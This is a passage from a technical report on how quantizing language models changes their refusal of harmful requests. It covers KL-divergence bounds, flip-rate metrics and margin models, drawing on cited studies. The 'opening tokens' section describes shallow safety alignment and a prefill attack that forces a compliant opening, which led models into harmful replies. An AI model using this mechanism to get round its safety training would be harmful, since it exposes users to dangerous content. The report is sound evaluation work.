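Finally, one sorts all possible replies into refusals and everything else. Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy is Not Enough*, prove that grouping outcomes in this way cannot increase total variation. With only two groups, total variation is just the difference between the two models' probabilities of refusing. Putting the steps together for a reply of T tokens,

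|refusal probability of original − refusal probability of build| ≤ √((KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KL_T) / 2)

If a build has a KL divergence of 0.01 nats at every token, and the first five tokens determine whether the reply is a refusal, only the divergences at those five tokens count. They sum to 0.05 nats, so the refusal probability can change by at most √(0.05/2), or about 16 percentage points. If the outcome depends on 100 tokens, the sum is 1 nat and the limit is 71 points. At 200 tokens the limit reaches 100 points, so it no longer rules out any change. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) uses the same steps for a different purpose, and its limit also grows with the square root of the reply's length.

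The table below applies the formula to the average KL divergences that llama.cpp reports for Llama 3 on Wikipedia text. This assumes that these averages also hold for replies to harmful prompts, which nobody checked for these builds.

| KL per token | Largest change in refusal, 5 tokens | Largest change, 100 tokens | Tokens at which the limit reaches 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0014 (Q8_0) | 6 points | 26 points | about 1,430 |
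| 0.0055 (Q6_K) | 12 points | 52 points | about 360 |
| 0.01 | 16 points | 71 points | 200 |
| 0.031 (Q4_K_M) | 28 points | no limit | about 65 |

Even for Q8_0, which most users treat as lossless, the guarantee over five tokens allows the loss of 6 refusals in 100.

The true change is usually well below the limit. Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026), in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, call Pinsker's inequality loose for this use, and their measurements support this. A 4-bit build of Llama-3.1-8B had a KL divergence of 0.0172, which limits total variation to 9.3%, and the measured value was 4.8%. Another build of the model had a KL divergence of 0.004, which limits total variation to 4.5%, and the measured value was 0.6%. Adding up total variation token by token gives a second valid limit. For the second build, this limit would be 3 points over five tokens,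 against 10 from Pinsker's inequality. Over 100 tokens, Pinsker's limit is tighter, at 45 points against 60.

Using the original's refusal rate can tighten the bound. *ThinkSafe* (2026) derives Pinsker's inequality from a stricter one, in which the KL divergence between just two outcomes cannot exceed the KL divergence between the full distributions. If the original refuses with probability a and the build with probability b, then a ln(a/b) + (1−a) ln((1−a)/(1−b)) is at most the KL divergence summed over the reply. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) notes that this form is never looser than Pinsker's square-root bound. For an original that refuses 99% of the time, a sum of 0.05 nats lets the build's rate fall to about 92%, a loss of 7 points instead of the 16 that Pinsker's inequality allows. For an original that refuses half the time, the stricter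 form still allows a loss of 15 points. A given amount of divergence can therefore lower the refusal rate most on prompts about which the original was undecided.

### Two conditions on the guarantee

The tester has to measure KL divergence on the original model's replies to harmful prompts. An average over Wikipedia includes no such replies, so a low average does not rule out a large divergence on them. Divergence also varies within a text. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko et al., 2026) compared a small reasoning model with its 3-bit AWQ build on the same worked solutions to mathematics problems. The KL divergence at each position had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the original model's uncertainty about the next token. It was highest at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", where the model might change course, and lowest at mathematical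 symbols and formatting. The paper did not test refusals, but if they follow the same pattern, divergence would be lower than average for confident refusals and higher for borderline ones.

Common practice meets at most part of this condition. *GGUF Quantization Quality Benchmark*, by localbench, puts its test samples into each model's chat format, which is closer to real use than Wikipedia, but it computes KL divergence on prompt tokens, not generated replies. Nikolić and colleagues scored replies in one variant of their measurement, by default replies that the original model had written. Their prompts cover instructions, conversation, code, mathematics, tool calls and several languages, but their description lists no harmful requests. KL divergence can also be measured on harmful prompts, as a later section discusses.

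The guarantee also holds only for sampled replies, where the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities. Suppose the original gives a refusing first word a probability of 0.501 and a compliant one 0.499, and the build gives them 0.499 and 0.501. The KL divergence is 0.000008 nats, and a user who samples would see refusals fall by 0.2 percentage points. Under *greedy decoding*, which always takes the most likely token, the build would go from always refusing to always complying. The cache experiments of Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou used greedy decoding, so even a very small KL divergence would not have ruled out Mistral-7B's loss of refusals. The section on flip rates covers how KL divergence relates to changes in the top token.

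Testers normally compute KL divergence at a temperature of 1, but many models have a recommended sampling temperature of 0.6 or 0.7. Sampling divides the gaps between tokens' log-probabilities by the temperature, so a rounding error that shifts a gap by 0.3 nats at a temperature of 1 shifts it by 0.5 nats at 0.6. When two tokens are almost equally likely, the divergence between the distributions that users sample from is therefore larger than the reported one.

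### The silent zone

This guarantee is so loose that KL divergence could be a good or bad predictor in practice. The most direct test so far is Nikolić and colleagues' comparison of Qwen and Devstral builds, which covers general quality, not refusal. They measured KL divergence on WikiText. Their composite score averages tests of code writing, instruction following, tool calls, and grade-school mathematics with and without images. For Devstral, it also includes harder mathematics and general knowledge.

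The strong overall correlations come from the damaged builds. Among the builds above the cut-offs of 0.064 and 0.027 nats, the correlation between divergence and score was −0.80 for Qwen and −0.94 for Devstral. Below the cut-offs, in the range called the *silent zone*, it was 0.00 and −0.24. The build closest to the original Qwen model had a KL divergence of 0.0082 and scored 0.724. The highest score, 0.731, came from one of ByteShape's own builds, which had six times the divergence.

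To improve the metric, they computed 14 variants, including the median and the 99th percentile in place of the mean, the ratio of perplexities, top-token agreement, a context of 8,192 tokens instead of 512, and the version that scores only replies. All 14 correlated with quality over the full range, but none did so significantly in the silent zone. They also measured KL divergence on the benchmark's own coding problems. Divergence was only 8% to 22% higher on the problems a build failed than on those it passed. When exactly one of two builds solved a problem, picking the one with the lower divergence was right 42% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

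The result follows partly from their definition of the silent zone, because they set each cut-off so that the correlation below it would be statistically insignificant. They therefore repeated the analysis on all builds that kept at least 99% of the original model's score, regardless of KL divergence, and found correlations of −0.07 for 18 Qwen builds and −0.23 for 22 Devstral builds. But this selection also removes most of the score differences that a metric could predict. When they allowed a loss of up to 2.5%, the correlations were −0.55 and −0.47.

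The confidence intervals are also wide. For the silent zones they run from −0.53 to +0.54 and from −0.63 to +0.33, which is consistent with either a moderately useful metric or a useless one. The tables also suggest that benchmark noise accounts for some of the missing correlation. Two publishers each released a Q6_K build of Devstral with the same size and the same KL divergence of 0.0027, but one scored 0.711 and the other 0.697. That gap is larger than the spread of scores in Devstral's silent zone when the 0.711 is excluded. No metric could reliably predict how builds rank on a score that varies this much between near-identical files.

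### Volume and direction

Nikolić and colleagues explain the silent zone with an identity. On a benchmark of N questions, let the volume be the number of questions on which the build and the original differ in correctness, and let f be the fraction of those on which the build is the one that is right. Then

score of build = score of original + volume × (2f − 1) / N

Suppose a build differs from the original on 20 of 500 questions. If it gains 12 and loses 8, f is 0.6 and its score rises by 0.8 points. If it gains 8 and loses 12, its score falls by 0.8 points. The identity is true by definition, but it allows a test of which factor KL divergence tracks. In the silent zone, KL divergence correlated with total volume at +0.94 for Qwen and +0.55 for Devstral. Its correlations with f were −0.14 and −0.41, neither significant. Among damaged builds, most changes lower the score, so volume alone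 predicts it, while changes near the original raise the score as well as lower it.

The same arithmetic applies to refusals if we count whether the model refuses instead of whether it is right. Under the 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B lost 50 refusals and gained 44, for a total of 94 changes and a net loss of six. A metric that tracked only the total would not show that the changes nearly cancelled out.

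When a model refuses nearly all harmful prompts, however, almost every change is a lost refusal. The original Qwen-2.5-7B refused 515 of the 520 prompts, so at most five changes could have been new refusals. On such a model, a metric that predicts how many harmful prompts change would also predict how many refusals disappear. This gives KL divergence a better chance on refusal than it had on code, where the original fails many problems and a build could solve some of them. The original answers most safe prompts that look dangerous, so nearly every change on those is a new over-refusal. To make use of this, KL divergence would have to be measured separately on each kind of prompt, because an average over both would mix lost refusals with new ones.

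### The case for KL

People who rely on KL divergence mostly argue that benchmark accuracy is a worse measure. Helcig and colleagues note that most models run with random sampling, so even an unquantized model's scores vary by about 1% between runs. They call benchmarks "a blunt instrument" for builds close to the original. Liu and colleagues also consider KL divergence more dependable than accuracy at around 4 bits. On the 2-billion-weight Qwen3.5, they found that plain rounding to 4 bits produced three times the KL divergence of GPTQ (0.192 against 0.064) but scored only 0.4 points lower on average over seven question sets. GuidedQuant, a variant of GPTQ, had about the same divergence as GPTQ but scored 1.1 points higher.

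KL divergence also registers changes that accuracy misses. Qamar and colleagues quantized five models to several widths and found that total variation generally grew as the bit width fell, while accuracy changed erratically. In an extreme case, a 4-bit build of Teuken-7B answered 68.7% of a set of common-sense questions correctly, against 68.9% for the original, although their distributions for the first token after the question differed by a total variation of 0.56. They prefer total variation because KL divergence has no upper limit and a few unlikely tokens can dominate it. Helcig and colleagues found a practical effect of such differences in two builds of Qwen3-8B that each kept about 99% or more of the original's accuracy. The build made to match the original's distribution closely reasoned at the same length as the original on grade-school mathematics problems. The build made only to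 keep the original's accuracy used 2.2% more tokens, a small difference but too consistent over 1,319 problems and three runs to be chance.

Helcig and colleagues also report that, for builds near the original, accuracy falls roughly linearly as KL divergence rises, across six model families. This is compatible with the silent zone because small losses of accuracy are hard to detect. Their figures for a 4-bit build of Llama-3.1-8B give a slope of about 1.2, so each 0.01 nats of divergence lowers accuracy by about 1.2% of the original's. That is no bigger than the variation between runs, so ranking two builds 0.01 nats apart would take many repeated benchmark runs. The slope also differs greatly between models. A 4-bit build of Llama-3.3-70B had a higher divergence, 0.0244, but lost only 0.1%. Helcig and colleagues therefore measure the slope afresh for each model, with one benchmark run on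 the original and one on a moderately damaged build, instead of using a fixed cut-off for all models.

A similar weak relation could exist between KL divergence and refusal, but none of this establishes it. A test with 450 harmful prompts and a standard error of 1.4 points would rarely detect such a relation between two good builds. Qamar and colleagues state that their divergence measures do not by themselves establish safety. *Comparing sub 50GB Llama 4 Scout quants (KLD/Top P)*, a post for people choosing between builds, makes the same point about quality in general. A build with a lower KL divergence is closer to the full model but not necessarily better.

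### Errors in computing small values

The KL divergence between a model and a good quantized build is so small that ordinary software can miscalculate it. If the two distributions differ by a relative amount δ, the divergence is on the order of δ², but the usual formulas compute it by adding and subtracting much larger terms, whose rounding errors can be as large as the result. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (Yang, Tang et al., 2026) measured this error in the KL divergence functions of PyTorch, the most common library for language model research.

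They computed the divergence between Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and six of its builds on 16,384 tokens of WikiText-2 in 16-bit arithmetic, and checked the results against 64-bit arithmetic. For the two 8-bit builds, the common function *kl_div* gave a mean KL divergence that was too low, by 19.0% for the GPTQ build and 4.4% for the one with plain rounding. It returned negative values at 30.2% and 12.3% of the tokens, respectively, although KL divergence cannot be negative. With its default way of averaging, the function returned exactly zero for both builds. A second function, meant for categorical distributions, returned infinity at 97% or more of the tokens, because about 38% of the probabilities rounded to zero in 16 bits.

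An error of 19% matters little when screening out damaged builds with a cut-off of 0.05 nats. It would lower the limit on how much refusal can change by only a tenth, because the limit depends on the square root of the divergence. The error matters more when ranking builds close to the original. When Yang and colleagues quantized one layer of the model at a time and ranked the 28 layers by KL divergence, the function put 19 of the 378 pairs in the wrong order. A reported value of exactly zero is worse, since it would imply that refusal cannot change at all. PyTorch users are usually advised to replace negative results with zero, which leaves the other errors in place. Yang and colleagues compute the divergence directly from the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, and their version matched the 64-bit reference at every token for all six builds.

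Storing the original model's outputs compactly introduces errors. llama.cpp saves the original's logits to a file as 16-bit integers. According to Debian's copy of its documentation, the figures listed for the 16-bit original show only the error from that conversion. Other testers keep just the most likely tokens at each position. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Nikolić and colleagues needed about 485 KB per position for the full vocabulary and 480 bytes for the top 60 tokens. They rescale the probabilities of those tokens to sum to 1 and add a fixed penalty when the build drops one of them. Helcig and colleagues sum over the top ten tokens without rescaling, so the result can be negative. If those ten hold 80% of the original's probability and 85% of the build's, in the same proportions, the sum is −0.05. Such a sum is usually close to the full divergence because most predictions concentrate on a few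 tokens, but Pinsker's inequality does not apply to it.

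## Flip rates and what they count

The limit KL divergence places on changes in refusal does not hold under greedy decoding, where the reply depends only on which token is most likely at each step. Flip rates count changes in output directly. But researchers use the word "flip" for changes in single tokens, in benchmark answers and in refusals, and the same quantized model can have very different rates of each.

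### Tokens, answers and refusals

A *token flip* is a position in a text at which the build's most likely next token differs from the original's. The tester feeds both models the same text, so both predict each token from the same preceding ones. For a text of T tokens,

token flip rate = (positions where the top tokens differ) / T

llama.cpp reports the complement of this rate as "same top token". Its Q4_K_M build of Llama 3 agreed with the original at 91.9% of positions, so its token flip rate was 8.1%.

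A *correctness flip* is a benchmark question that goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right after quantization. For N questions,

correctness flip rate = (right → wrong + wrong → right) / N

A question that both models get wrong does not count, even if they give different wrong answers.

For *refusal flips*, harmful requests that only the original refuses, the usual rate is the ConditionalFlip score of Xu and colleagues:

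refusal flip rate = (refused by the original, answered by the build) / (refused by the original)

This rate counts changes in one direction only, and it ignores every prompt that the original answered. Two other quantities cover both directions. *Churn* is the share of all prompts whose label changes, and *net shift* is the resulting change in the refusal rate:

churn = (refusals lost + refusals gained) / N

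net shift = (refusals gained − refusals lost) / N

The choice of metric matters a great deal for Mistral-7B with a 4-bit cache. On AdvBench, the model lost 50 refusals and gained 44, which gives a refusal flip rate of 15.2%, a churn of 18.1% and a net shift of −1.2 points.

Token flips and refusal flips are only loosely related. A quantized model that writes "I can't" where the original wrote "I cannot" has flipped a token but still refuses, while a single flip from "I" to "Sure" at the start may change the whole reply.

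### Answers that change while accuracy holds

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues introduced the correctness flip, and the distinction between capability and distance metrics, in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024). They tested five chat models, Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights and Yi with 6 and 34 billion, on seven question sets. They used six quantization schemes at 8 or 4 bits, among them GPTQ, AWQ and the bitsandbytes library. Accuracy mostly stayed within 1% of the original model's. The table gives their results on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, with the change in accuracy in percentage points followed by the share of answers that flipped.

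| Model | Original accuracy | GPTQ, 8 bits | GPTQ, 4 bits | AWQ, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 47.2% | +0.08 / 0.6% | −0.58 / 8.3% | −0.62 / 7.5% |
| Llama-2-13B | 53.5% | +0.07 / 0.4% | −0.14 / 6.5% | −0.15 / 6.4% |
| Llama-2-70B | 63.2% | −0.01 / 0.3% | −0.45 / 4.3% | −0.76 / 4.1% |
| Yi-6B | 63.0% | +0.15 / 1.4% | −1.53 / 9.4% | −1.00 / 7.7% |
| Yi-34B | 74.9% | +0.03 / 1.1% | −1.71 / 7.1% | −0.68 / 4.5% |

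Flip rates depended on more than the number of bits. SmoothQuant, which rounds both weights and activations to 8 bits, flipped 13.6% of Llama-2-7B's answers, more than any 4-bit scheme did on that model.

Gains and losses nearly cancel, which is surprising because a changed right answer is always a loss, while a changed wrong answer can become any of three other options, only one of them right. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the *top margin*, the gap in probability between the model's top two answer options. (Elsewhere in this report, "margin" means a gap in log-probability between tokens.) On MMLU, Llama-2-70B had an average top margin of 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Rounding shifts all the probabilities a little, so it mostly changes answers with small margins, which are more often wrong.

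For example, quantizing Llama-2-13B to 4 bits with GPTQ changed 6.1% of the original model's right answers and 14.4% of its wrong ones. The original was right on 53.5% of the questions, so the quantized model lost right answers on about 3.3% of all questions and changed wrong answers on another 6.7%. Accuracy fell by only 0.14 points, so nearly half of the changed wrong answers must have become right. Dutta and colleagues note that a changed wrong answer has a better than one-in-three chance of becoming right because the model does not assign equal probability to the remaining options.

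They also found that KL divergence tracked flips closely, with a rank correlation of 0.981 on MMLU. A high correlation was easier to get because they computed the divergence on the answer options of the same questions, not on unrelated text, and because the builds ranged from almost no flips to nearly 14%. The correlation does not show that KL divergence on Wikipedia would predict flips on an exam, or that KL divergence could rank builds that all flip about 1% of answers.

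Flips were more common when the model had to write a long answer. An 8-bit bitsandbytes build of the base Llama-2-70B scored 54.3% on grade-school math problems, against 54.6% for the original, but 14.3% of its answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. On the trivia questions of TriviaQA, 2.1% of the same build's answers flipped.

A flip may not harm the user. Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 score the builds on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations. All six quantized versions of Llama-2-70B scored between 6.80 and 7.23 out of 10, below the original's 7.43. Among the larger models, builds with more MMLU flips generally scored lower, but this pattern did not hold among the smaller ones. Llama-2-13B scored higher with SmoothQuant than without it (6.86 against 6.52), although 8.7% of its MMLU answers had flipped. Dutta and colleagues attribute such gains to noise in GPT-4's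 scoring, and call flips "only a warning" that behaviour has changed.

### Flips that quantization did not cause

Some flips would occur without quantization. *Chinese Decision* (2026) describes three models, with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion weights, that choose among listed options. On 307,900 decisions, converting them to Q8_0 changed accuracy by at most 0.018 points, but between 948 and 1,240 answers changed correctness in each direction. The developers had trained each model by adding a small set of extra weights. Merging those into the main weights slightly changes the arithmetic, and this alone changed 0.45% to 0.68% of the top choices, compared with 0.81% to 1.08% for Q8_0.

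*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) found a similar floor for Clef, a 27-billion-weight decision model. Running the same 16-bit weights in a different server or file format changed 0.5% of its decisions. A Q8_0 build changed 0.8%, and a Q4_K_M build changed 3.2% with no measurable change in accuracy. A tester who finds that 1% of a build's answers flipped therefore needs to run the original twice, on the software that will serve the build, before attributing the flips to rounding.

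### Correctness agreement from 8 bits to 2

*The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, July 2026) proposes a related score, *correctness agreement*, which is the share of questions that both the original model and the quantized build answer correctly. If both have accuracy α, their agreement can range from max(0, 2α − 1) to α. For two models that each score 60%, it can be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

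Rababah and colleagues used llama.cpp to quantize four models with 3 to 8 billion weights into eight formats, from Q8_0 to Q2_K, and tested them on three multiple-choice sets. Agreement with the original model barely changed from 8 bits to 4 and fell at 2. On ARC, a set of school science questions, agreement for Llama-3.1-8B was 62.0% at Q8_0, 61.9% at Q4_K and 59.3% at Q2_K. For the 3-billion-weight Llama, it was 57.3%, 57.3% and 50.2% at the same formats.

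The study's headline flip rate is too high because it includes questions that both models got wrong. The highest agreement was 68.2%, for Mistral-7B at Q6_K on ARC, and the study counts the other 31.8% of decisions as flips. The original model scored 80.8% and the quantized build 71.0%, so 12.6% of the answers went from right to wrong and 2.8% from wrong to right, a correctness flip rate of 15.4%.

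Even that figure is probably a poor measure of the effect of rounding. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 81.1% to 64.2% on ARC at Q8_0 and then stayed at about 64% down to 3 bits, while Vicuna-7B gained more than 10 points at Q8_0. Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity on WikiText-2 rose from 6.45 to 8.12 at Q8_0, although the same format left the perplexity of the similar Llama 3 unchanged in llama.cpp's own tests. Such large changes at the mildest format, with little change after it, suggest that Rababah and colleagues scored the originals and the quantized builds with different software or settings. The quantized formats can still be compared with one another, but the gap between them and the original does not reliably measure the effect of quantization.

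### Reading a divergence as a number of flips

Most reports give a KL divergence but no flip rate, so it would help to convert one into the other. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured both, along with total variation, on 802 altered copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion weights. The alterations came from nine families: four forms of quantization (plain rounding, GPTQ, AWQ and cache quantization), three forms of pruning, one that removed whole layers, and one, with 73 copies, that only added random noise to the weights. The original and the altered copy predicted every token of the same text. The original had written that text itself, as replies to mathematics and exam questions or continuations of Wikipedia articles, except in one set that used the real Wikipedia continuations.

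The token flip rate was almost equal to total variation. The median ratio of flips to total variation was 1.05, and 95% of the copies had ratios between 0.89 and 1.29. A total variation of 0.05 therefore indicates that about 5% of the top tokens changed, and this estimate requires no fitting to the model or the text.

For a given model and text, the flip rate grew roughly as the square root of the KL divergence, and all nine families followed nearly the same curve. The multiplier depended on the model and the text, ranging from 0.13 to 0.565. At a KL divergence of 0.01 nats, whose square root is 0.1, between 1.3% and 5.7% of tokens would therefore flip. Changing only the text shifted the multiplier by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6.

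Felicio took all pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10% and checked how often the copy with more flips had the lower divergence. Across different models and texts, this happened in 10.8% of pairs for KL divergence and 1.3% for total variation. Within one model and one text, it happened in only 0.2% of pairs for KL divergence. KL divergence is therefore less reliable for comparing figures from different reports, such as one publisher's figure on Wikipedia and another's on chat prompts.

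### Where the square root comes from

As a simplified example, suppose there are only two possible tokens, A and B. Across many positions, the original model's probability for A is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and rounding lowers it by 0.02 everywhere.

Rounding moves 0.02 of probability from A to B at every position, so total variation is 0.02 at each one. The top token changes only where A's probability was between 0.50 and 0.52, which is 2% of positions, so the flip rate equals the total variation. If rounding lowers A's probability by 0.04 instead, both double.

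KL divergence behaves differently. Write the build's probability for a token as the original's multiplied by (1 + δ). For small δ, the log-ratio in the KL formula, ln(p/q), is close to −δ + δ²/2. The formula weights each term by p and adds them up. The sum of p × δ is zero, because it is the total change in probability and both distributions add up to 1. Only the squared part is left:

KL ≈ ½ × Σ p × δ²

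Doubling every δ therefore quadruples the KL divergence. At a position where A's probability starts at 0.50, lowering it by 0.02 gives a divergence of 0.0008 nats, and lowering it by 0.04 gives 0.0032. The number of flips only doubles, so it grows as the square root of the KL divergence.

llama.cpp's table for Llama 3 follows this pattern roughly. From Q8_0 to Q2_K the KL divergence rises about 320-fold, from 0.0014 to 0.445, and the square root of that is 18. The share of flipped tokens rises about 13-fold, from 2.3% to 28.9%.

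The multiplier varies because testers average KL divergence over the whole text before the square root is taken. Two texts of 100 tokens can both average 0.01 nats, one with a divergence of 0.01 at every position and the other with 0.1 at ten positions and zero elsewhere. Taking the root at each position first gives an average of 0.1 for the even text and 0.032 for the uneven one. In Felicio's data, total variation at a position was a little under half the root of its KL divergence, so about 5% of tokens would flip in the even text and under 2% in the uneven one, despite the same reported score. Felicio found that this unevenness accounted for about 70% of the variation in the multiplier. The unevenness was greatest on mathematics solutions, where the model is nearly certain of most tokens and the divergence is concentrated in a few.

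Athmaram, Ma and Rao (2026), in *TempQuant*, found that KL divergence was similarly concentrated in a 3-bit GPTQ build of Qwen3-4B. The positions where the top token flipped were a small share of the text but contributed most of the divergence.

Real text differs from the two-token case. It has more close calls than an even spread would produce, which raises flips relative to total variation. Tokens outside the top two also gain and lose probability, which raises total variation without causing flips. Felicio found that these two effects largely offset each other, though no theorem requires them to. Felicio also proved that the top token can change only if total variation at that position is at least half the gap in probability between the original's top two tokens. If the original gives its first choice 0.90 and its second 0.06, total variation there must reach 0.42 before greedy decoding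 picks something else.

### How far the conversion carries

Felicio wrote down predictions for eight of the models before testing them on a new kind of text, solutions to Python exercises. The ratio of flips to total variation stayed between 0.98 and 1.05 in all eight. Three predictions about KL divergence each failed in at least half the models. In a second test, on three new models using real quantization software, 37 of 38 builds stayed within the earlier range, but the ratio for Mistral-Nemo-12B on code dropped to 0.91. An 8-bit floating-point format produced invalid numbers in 10 of 12 runs, so the study provides no evidence about that format.

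The square-root relationship also fails for badly damaged models. Above a KL divergence of about 0.25 nats, the flip rate grows faster than the square root, and plain rounding to 2 bits changed 94% to 100% of the top tokens. When the damage is slight, ties distort the count. In models that store their raw scores in 16 bits, the top two tokens have exactly the same score at about 1% of positions, and the slightest disturbance can reverse their order.

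Builds that advertise a lower KL divergence reduce token flips by a smaller proportion, since cutting the divergence to a quarter only halves the number of changed tokens. Google trained some versions of its Gemma 3 models to withstand 4-bit rounding. Felicio rounded these versions to 4 bits and compared them with the ordinary 16-bit Gemma 3 models. Their KL divergence was 29% to 57% of what the same rounding produced in the ordinary models, but they had 55% to 77% as many token flips.

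Felicio also tried the conversion on speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes tokens and a larger one keeps those that match its own choice. Total variation predicted the share of tokens kept with an average error of 1.1% to 2.4%, while KL divergence was off by 2.5% to 5.1% on mathematics and by about 20% on code.

Flip rates don't measure whether the flips do harm. Two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B each had a KL divergence of 0.10 nats on mathematics problems and nearly the same flip rate, but one lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8.

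### Equal churn, different refusal rates

The same ambiguity affects refusals. Suppose the original model refuses 400 of 500 harmful prompts, and two builds each change the label on 60 of them.

| | Build A | Build B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals lost | 30 | 50 |
| Refusals gained | 30 | 10 |
| Churn | 12% | 12% |
| Refusal flip rate | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| Refusal rate, original → build | 80% → 80% | 80% → 72% |

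Counting changes in either direction, both builds have a flip rate of 12%, although build B's refusal rate has fallen by 8 points. Nikolić and colleagues described the same distinction between the volume and direction of changes for benchmark scores. The one-directional refusal flip rate differs between the two builds, but it is still 7.5% for the build that refuses exactly as often as the original.

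Churn still limits the net shift, since a build that changes 12% of the labels cannot move the refusal rate by more than 12 points. It can also be used to estimate the net shift that chance alone would produce. If each of the 60 changes were equally likely to go either way, gains and losses would typically differ by about √60, or 8 prompts, which is 1.5 points. Build B's difference of 40 is five times that. A split of 34 lost and 26 gained would be well within chance.

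Some churn is normal. 8-bit builds changed 3% to 10% of the labels with no clear change in the rate in three small models tested by Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*

### What a token flip rate on ordinary text can tell about refusal

A high token flip rate on Wikipedia is a good reason to reject a build. The Q2_K build of Llama 3 chooses a different token from the original at 29% of positions, so it would be unwise to assume that its refusals are unaffected.

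A low token flip rate is much weaker evidence, because the two counts are strictly linked only on the original's replies to harmful prompts. Under greedy decoding, if the build's top token matches the original's at every position of such a reply, the build writes the same reply and so refuses if the original did. Matching top tokens on Wikipedia doesn't guarantee this, because the token flip rate changes with the text. Felicio's ratio doesn't remove this problem, since it converts total variation into flips only on the text where the tester measured it.

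The flip rate also gives every position the same weight. If Q4_K_M's 8.1% rate held for the first token of 500 refusals, about 40 replies would open with a different token. Most of those replies might still decline in other words, or most might comply. Which happens depends on how strongly the original model favored each refusal and which token was its second choice, and an average over encyclopedia articles measures neither.

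## Why refusal can turn on a few tokens

Refusal training mostly changes how a reply begins. A model that would have opened with "Sure" learns to open with "I'm sorry" or "I can't", and the rest of the reply tends to follow from that. This is one explanation of how a quantized model can keep good average scores and still lose refusals, since changes to a few tokens among hundreds barely affect an average. Two other explanations are that the original model may have favored refusal by only a small margin, and that refusal may depend on a small part of its activations. There is some evidence for each explanation, but little of it comes from counting refusals in quantized models.

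### The opening tokens

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared safety-trained models with counterparts that lacked the training. They measured the KL divergence between the two at each token position and found that most of it was in the first few tokens of the reply, which they call *shallow safety alignment*. Making refusing phrases more likely in only those first few tokens made a model without safety training about as safe as a trained one.

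That divergence compares a model with and without safety training, so it does not measure rounding. It shows where rounding could undo the training. For example, an original model might open its reply to a harmful request in one of two ways, with a refusing token at a probability of 0.55 or a complying token at 0.45. The margin, the gap in log-probability between them, is ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20 nats. If rounding shifts the gap by 0.30 nats toward compliance, the margin becomes −0.10 and the probabilities become 0.475 and 0.525. The KL divergence at this position is

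0.55 × ln(0.55/0.475) + 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.525) ≈ 0.011 nats

Sampled replies would open with a refusal 7.5 percentage points less often. Under greedy decoding, the original model always opens with the refusing token and the quantized build always opens with the complying one.

This difference almost disappears in an average. If the reply is 300 tokens long and the two models agree everywhere else, the mean KL divergence over the reply is about 0.00004 nats, less than a thirtieth of llama.cpp's figure for Q8_0. The quantized model's perplexity on the original model's refusal rises by about 0.05%.

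The same shift has much less effect on a confident refusal. If the original model gives the refusing token a probability of 0.99, a shift of 0.30 nats lowers it to 0.987. The KL divergence is about 0.0005 nats, and the greedy reply does not change.

Kaya tested how much the opening matters by writing the first eight tokens of a compliant reply into the model's turn and letting it continue. The original Qwen2.5-3B almost never complied with the harmful requests without a forced opening, but with one, an automated judge found harmful content in 18.0% of its replies. Human labels suggest that the judge missed many. The opening therefore has a large effect, though in most cases the model still did not deliver the harmful content. Many of the 4-bit build's replies followed the forced opening with a preamble that sounded like a refusal, then began to comply.

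Xu and colleagues' cache experiments also show that the critical stretch varies in length. With a quantized cache, Qwen-2.5-7B's replies always differed from the original's at the first token, while Mistral-7B's first differed anywhere from token 1 to token 31. A refusal does not necessarily fail where the wording first differs, but a tester who checks only the first token would miss some of the changes in Mistral-7B's replies. KL divergence also gives a weaker guarantee over a longer stretch. At 0.01 nats per token, the limit on the change in refusal rate rises from 16 percentage points for five tokens to 39 for 31 tokens.

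Newer training methods deliberately spread the change over more of the reply. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains models to reason about safety before answering, and reports a high KL divergence from the base model throughout replies to safety prompts. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the trained model assesses the conversation and then writes a token that states its decision. The divergence between versions with and without the safety training spreads over the assessment, peaks near the decision token and then fades. The tokens that matter in such a model may still be few, but they are no longer the first ones.

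### Close decisions

The worked example reversed a refusal that the original held at 55% and left one held at 99% intact. The margin account generalises this. In its simplest form, rounding adds a random error to every margin, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. A decision with margin m then changes with probability

P(flip) = Φ(−m / σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. *QuantiBias* (2026), a study of biased output in quantized models, derives how the error grows as the bit width falls. Each bit removed doubles the rounding step, so the typical error in the weights doubles too. For small errors, σ should double along with it. The table uses an arbitrary starting value of 0.3 nats and removes one bit at a time.

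| Original margin (nats) | Probability of refusing opener | Flips at σ = 0.3 | Flips at σ = 0.6 | Flips at σ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 25% | 37% | 43% |
| 0.6 | 65% | 2.3% | 16% | 31% |
| 1.2 | 77% | 0.003% | 2.3% | 16% |
| 4.6 | 99% | almost none | almost none | 0.006% |

Refusals with wide margins barely change over several steps of compression, while those with narrow margins start to change immediately. *QuantiBias* proposes this as an explanation for its own results, in which models kept refusing openly harmful requests at lower precision while bias in their open-ended writing grew worse. It suggests that explicit refusals have wide margins because safety training reinforces them directly. This mechanism is consistent with the study's measurements, but the study does not claim to prove it.

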